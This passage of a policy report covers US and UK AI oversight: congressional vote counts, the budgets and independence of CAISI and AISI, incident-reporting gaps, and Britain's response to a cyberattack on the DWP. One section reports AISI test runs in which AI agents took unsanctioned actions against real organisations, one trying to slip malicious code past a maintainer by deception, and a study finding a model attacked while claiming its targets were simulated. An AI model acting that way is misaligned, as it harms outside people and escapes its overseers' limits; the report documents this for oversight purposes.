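Representative Ted Lieu, whom House Democrats elected as caucus chair on 18 November, would reject a bill that treats federal standards as a ceiling. He is drafting his own bill on testing, audits and disclosure. Democrats won both the House and the Senate on 3 November and will control them from January, as PBS News' *Democrats take control of the Senate after winning key midterm races* (2026) reported.

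Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate. Overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. Wiblin gives the Democrats 56 Senate seats and at least 250 in the House. The Indian Express' *US midterm election results 2026* (2026), drawing on the Associated Press and other news organisations, gave them 54 Senate seats on 4 November, including allied independents. Mississippi was nearly tied and a Republican was ahead in Alaska, so Wiblin's Senate figure is right only if the Democrats won both. In the House, NBC News projected at least 255 Democratic seats, according to NDTV Profit's *US Midterm Election Results 2026* (2026).

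With 54 to 56 senators, a united Democratic Party would need four to six Republicans to end debate and 11 to 13 to override a veto. In the House, it would need about 35 to 40 Republicans to override. Wiblin thinks an AI bill could probably get 60 Senate votes, because several Republican senators have led calls for action. He thinks an override would be pretty hard at today's level of concern.

Trump might not veto every bill, though. His administration has long wanted to displace state AI laws, and in December 2025 he ordered the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband money from states whose AI laws it considered onerous. A federal ceiling on state rules might persuade him to sign binding rules that he would otherwise reject, but the bill would lose Democratic votes. Wiblin also sees ways to work around a veto. Congress could pass measures that are popular in both parties, perhaps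 including incident reporting and whistleblower protection. It could also negotiate over bills that a president finds hard to veto, such as the annual defence bill, where Wiblin thinks the most obvious request would be funding for the federal AI centre. Neither route looks likely to produce a complete system of licensed evaluators.

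## The American and British AI institutes: government capacity to test and respond

The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) is a small division of the US Commerce Department that tests new models. Congress might fund it through the defence bill. Britain's equivalent, the AI Security Institute (AISI), has about eight times as much money and tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. Neither has a statutory power to make a company hand over a model. They still matter, because a reporting law or a shutdown power is of little use to a government that employs nobody who can judge how dangerous a model is.

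### Money, staff and independence

CAISI gets $10 million a year, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). If a specialist costs $250,000 a year, that would pay for 40 people, about a third of the number at the EU's AI Office, and leave nothing for computing. Staff have also left the centre. AISI's annual budget is about £66 million, according to Reporter.gr's *ΗΠΑ*, a Greek news report. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that in October the British government promised AISI a further £120 million.

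| | CAISSI | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | $10 million | About £66 million, before the October increase |
| Leadership | An acting director since July | A director, Henry de Zoete |
| Access to unreleased models | By agreement with developers | By agreement with developers, which Washington has interrupted once |
| Publication | Stopped by August 2026 | Continuing |
| Part of | The Commerce Department, with an informal line to the White House | The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology |

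CAISSI lost two directors in 2026. Collin Burns lasted only days in April. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, citing The Washington Post, says the White House removed Burns after realising he had worked for Anthropic. Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, took over that month and resigned in July. Arvind Raman, who heads CAISSI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, has since done both jobs. Burns' removal could make recruitment harder, because many of the people best qualified to test frontier models have worked for a company that builds them.

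CAISI also stopped publishing its reports on the safety of particular AI systems, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Officials may still be using the results in private, but customers, allied governments and outside scientists can't learn from them or point out mistakes. AISI issued its first public review of AI trends in December 2025, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*, and has since published an account of a serious accident in its laboratory.

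Two former officials told the Associated Press anonymously that a White House office had recently asked CAISI's staff to report to it informally. Critics worry that the administration could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others think that being closer to President Trump could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. They have a point, since a centre with an acting director and $10 million has little influence of its own and needs its warnings to reach someone who can act on them.

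Representative Jay Obernolte wants Congress to make CAISI permanent by law. Such a law could set the centre's budget, require it to publish its findings with sensitive details removed, and let its staff brief the president without making the centre answer to the White House.

AISI isn't independent of government either, since it belongs to a ministry and ministers decide its funding. Its greater weakness is that it relies on American companies, and therefore on the American government, for the models it tests.

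In September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without letting AISI test it first, which it had never done before, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. Later that month, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until American officials had tested them. A senior official said the government wanted to secure American systems first, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*.

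That is a reasonable aim, but if CAISSI does the testing, allies will have to wait for an organisation with an eighth of AISI's budget. The White House relented in October after lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, and AISI began testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Narayan was careful not to promise that the access would last. He said in The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* that a country that relies on others' technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

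### AISI's test runs in July 2026

In late July, two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, AISI gave AI agents a hacking challenge on simulated networks. It ran the challenge 122 times across seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project by deceiving its maintainer, who spotted the code and rejected it. AISI found no evidence that any of the actions had caused real harm.

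Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, spread over 9 of its 43 runs (21 per cent). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in one of its 35 runs (3 per cent). These percentages are poor estimates of how often the models would misbehave elsewhere. Most of the actions were part of one agent's sustained effort, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind, so the runs weren't independent.

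The other five models did nothing like this, but they had only 44 runs in total, or about nine each. A model that misbehaved in a quarter of its runs would still have about a 1 in 13 chance of completing nine runs without misbehaving.

The test conditions were also unusual. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, so the models differed from those customers can buy. It had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible to complete as intended, although agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed. None broke out of AISI's test environment, because they already had the access they used.

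Even so, few other organisations could have found this. Developers give AISI access to versions of their models with some safeguards turned off, and AISI can run rival companies' models on the same task and publish the results. A private evaluator that relied on developers to renew its contracts might have been slower to publish.

A possible excuse for Mythos 5 is that it thought its targets were part of the simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, October 2026) describes experiments at AISI that tested this. In simulated copies of the original test, Mythos 5 often claimed that its targets were simulated but gave invalid reasons. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models produced similar results. The researchers advise testers to count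 bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model writes that its surroundings are fake, which makes AISI's findings on Astra harder to dismiss.

The episode also shows that a government tester can cause an accident. The behaviour began on 25 July, but AISI noticed it only on 28 July, when general security software flagged unusual data leaving its systems. Staff then stopped every run within about an hour. AISI admits that it kept allowing internet access without reconsidering the risk as models improved. It is adding live monitoring and tighter network limits, and plans an outside review by METR. Incident-reporting laws that apply only to developers wouldn't require a state laboratory to disclose an accident like this one, and should be extended to do so.

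### What the Super Intelligence Force has to do

The United States has added a coordinating body, the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. The other members are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office.

STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026), drawing on Reuters, reports that the Force coordinates federal work to keep America ahead in AI. It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and recommend a role for the government, so the report would be due around the start of February. It will also examine how companies and agencies now report AI-related hacks and other incidents, and how the government could respond better with its existing powers. The Force reports to Trump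 and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

The Force is therefore a committee that writes a report, and Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move* notes that the administration isn't presenting it as a conventional regulator. Its review of incident reporting could still be valuable because nobody in Washington is clearly responsible for that reporting, but the review is limited to existing powers, so it can't create a duty to report.

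Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, told the Associated Press that choosing Clayton and the Pentagon official treats model safety as a matter of national security and secrecy, to the detriment of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. The Federal Trade Commission protects consumers, so its chairman's membership slightly weakens this criticism. The concern about secrecy is fair because the government's own testers have stopped publishing.

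### The first 72 hours of an alert

Suppose that at 2 a.m. on a Saturday, monitoring at a Californian AI developer shows that agents from an internal test have been inside other organisations' computers since Thursday and are still active. The victims include an American hospital chain and a British water company, but nobody has been hurt yet.

The developer may have no legal duty to alert any government before the 72 hours are up. Because nobody has been hurt, California's SB 53 probably wouldn't require a report. New York's act isn't yet in force, and the EU's Code would give a signatory five days to report.

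Two bills in Congress would help. The FRONTIER Act would require a report to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June, would also cover models that a company uses only internally, as Fist and colleagues explain.

The British government would be more likely to hear from the water company. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which is still before Parliament, would require essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours, but a victim can't report an attack it hasn't noticed. In October Narayan promised amendments to deal with loss of control, including the reporting of serious incidents and near misses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*.

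By Saturday morning, officials would want to know what the agents can do, whether any are still running and whether the developer's account is right. AISI is the best placed to help, having stopped runaway agents in its own tests in an hour and then reviewed all 122 runs. But those agents were on AISI's machines, and it would need an invitation to examine a Californian company's logs. CAISI is closer, but it has less money and no permanent director, and it would also need the company's cooperation. For most of the weekend, both governments would probably have to rely on the developer's judgement.

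Emergency access is much easier to agree before an incident than during one. A short agreement could name the people who may enter, the records they may see and a phone line that is always staffed. Narayan said in October that AISI, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the ministry responsible for digital affairs would develop ways to contain incidents involving AI agents, but many details were still unsettled.

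Both countries have established agencies that warn victims. In the United States, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) sends warnings to companies. In Britain, the NCSC does this, partly through a free service that organisations can join. Neither agency can warn a victim the developer hasn't identified. Australia's government did not hear for 84 days that an OpenAI agent had entered its Medicare portal.

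Warnings also work better when they are specific. On 22 October, governments and companies around the world took websites offline after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a common programming language. Each organisation could check whether it used PHP. A hospital warned that agents "may have entered some systems" would have much less information to act on.

If the developer refused to stop the agents, American officials would have no law written to compel it, though the Commerce Department could try another export letter like the one it sent Anthropic in June. The British government rejected a last-resort shutdown power in September. Its spokesperson said in LBC's *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch'* that blocking models in Britain would not stop people from developing or misusing them elsewhere. That is true here because the agents run on computers in California. A British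 minister could only call the company or Washington, so the government should decide beforehand who calls and whom they ask for.

The hospital chain and the water company would have to do most of the work of restoring services themselves. Even after the developer had stopped every agent, they would need to find out what the agents had changed before reconnecting anything, which can easily take longer than 72 hours. Britain had a real example in November.

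### The attack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions

On 26 November attackers tried to break into the systems of the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays Britain's state pension and most working-age benefits. The department took its online services down as a precaution. Six weeks earlier, Narayan had called a breach of the country's cyber defences likely, "if not inevitable".

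Seventy-two hours later the services were still down. The platform for Universal Credit, a benefit that 8.4 million people received in August, came back on 2 December, six days after the attack. New claimants still couldn't prove their identity online, and the Department for Work and Pensions gave no date for restoring the remaining services. It explained in *Temporary disruption to some DWP online services* that restoring them too quickly could put customers at greater risk.

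The department said that its regular payments, about 2.5 million a day worth £1.3 billion, went out as normal. It also put 600 extra staff on its helplines and promised not to penalise people who couldn't update their details online. Prime Minister Andy Burnham credited a "well-rehearsed plan" in LBC's *Cyber attack on DWP was 'AI-enabled', says Burnham*. He had a reason to praise the plan, but the continued payments are good evidence that the department could work without its website.

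It's less certain that AI was involved in the attack. Burnham told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that the attackers appeared to have used AI, judging by how fast they moved and what they did. Later in the same answer, he said the government was "confirming" it. Martin (2026) points out in *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says* that Downing Street's wording that day was weaker, saying only that the speed and nature of the attack "suggested" AI tools. The work and pensions secretary, Pat McFadden, told Parliament that his department believed AI had enabled the attack.

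The government has not named a suspect or said which agency reached this conclusion, what tools the attackers used, or whether AI helped human hackers or ran the attack by itself. Officials inferred the use of AI from how the attack looked, and investigators had published no forensic evidence for it by early December. Speed alone is weak evidence of AI use, because hackers have long used ordinary automated tools. Nothing suggests that a developer lost control of a model.

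The inference is plausible, though. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* reports that the NCSC has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, with attackers exploiting old weaknesses, but faster, more persistently and at low cost. If so, fixing known flaws quickly is one of the best defences against these attacks, and it helps whether or not AI was involved in a particular case. Narayan says a central monitoring service has cut the government's time to fix identified weaknesses from 50 days to eight.

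### Published plans and exercises

Britain has published more about its emergency planning than it had a year ago. The National Risk Register, which the government updated in July, now includes cyberattacks on water supplies, police communications and national data infrastructure, and cites the spread of more sophisticated AI tools. In 2027 ministers and hundreds of officials will take part in Operation ALBISTON SHADOW, a simulation of cyberattacks and other national security threats lasting several days. IBTimes UK's *UK Warns AI Could Target Water Supplies and Police Systems* describes it as the country's largest home defence exercise in decades. The Cabinet Office is also revising the government's classified emergency response plans, the "War Books", for the first time since 2004.

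After the DWP attack, Burnham ordered a review of every department's cyber defences and created a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. A National Cyber Action Plan is due on 9 December, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

In the United States, CISA ran two tabletop exercises with companies on AI security incidents in 2024, and in January 2025 it published a playbook for sharing information about such incidents. Sharing is voluntary, and the playbook predates the breaches of summer 2026.

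These plans deal mostly with people who attack computer systems, sometimes using AI. A loss of control over AI differs in ways that an exercise could test. The company that knows most may be in another country and worried about being sued. The attacker makes no demands, and officials have nobody to negotiate with. Victims may not know they have been harmed. ALBISTON SHADOW would be a good chance to rehearse this, with an American developer taking part and officials trying to reach the company at night.

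Fist and colleagues at the Institute for Progress include resilience among their seven policy areas, meaning faster development of technologies that help society withstand and recover from disruption by AI. They list state capacity separately, as the government's ability to understand and respond to automated AI research. They want every measure to be cheap or clearly useful even if automated research and its dangers never arrive. Preparations for recovery often meet that test. For example, a department that can pay pensions without its website is better prepared for a flood, a software fault or a human hacker, as well as for an AI agent.

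A government has to fund testers as well as resilience, because it needs to know what to prepare for. Britain's October budget added £500 million to a package that covers both, including frontier AI testing, cyber defences, and protection for schools, hospitals and councils. The government also plans a laboratory that will use AI to detect and track biological threats. At £100 million, it would cost more than ten times CAISI's annual funding.
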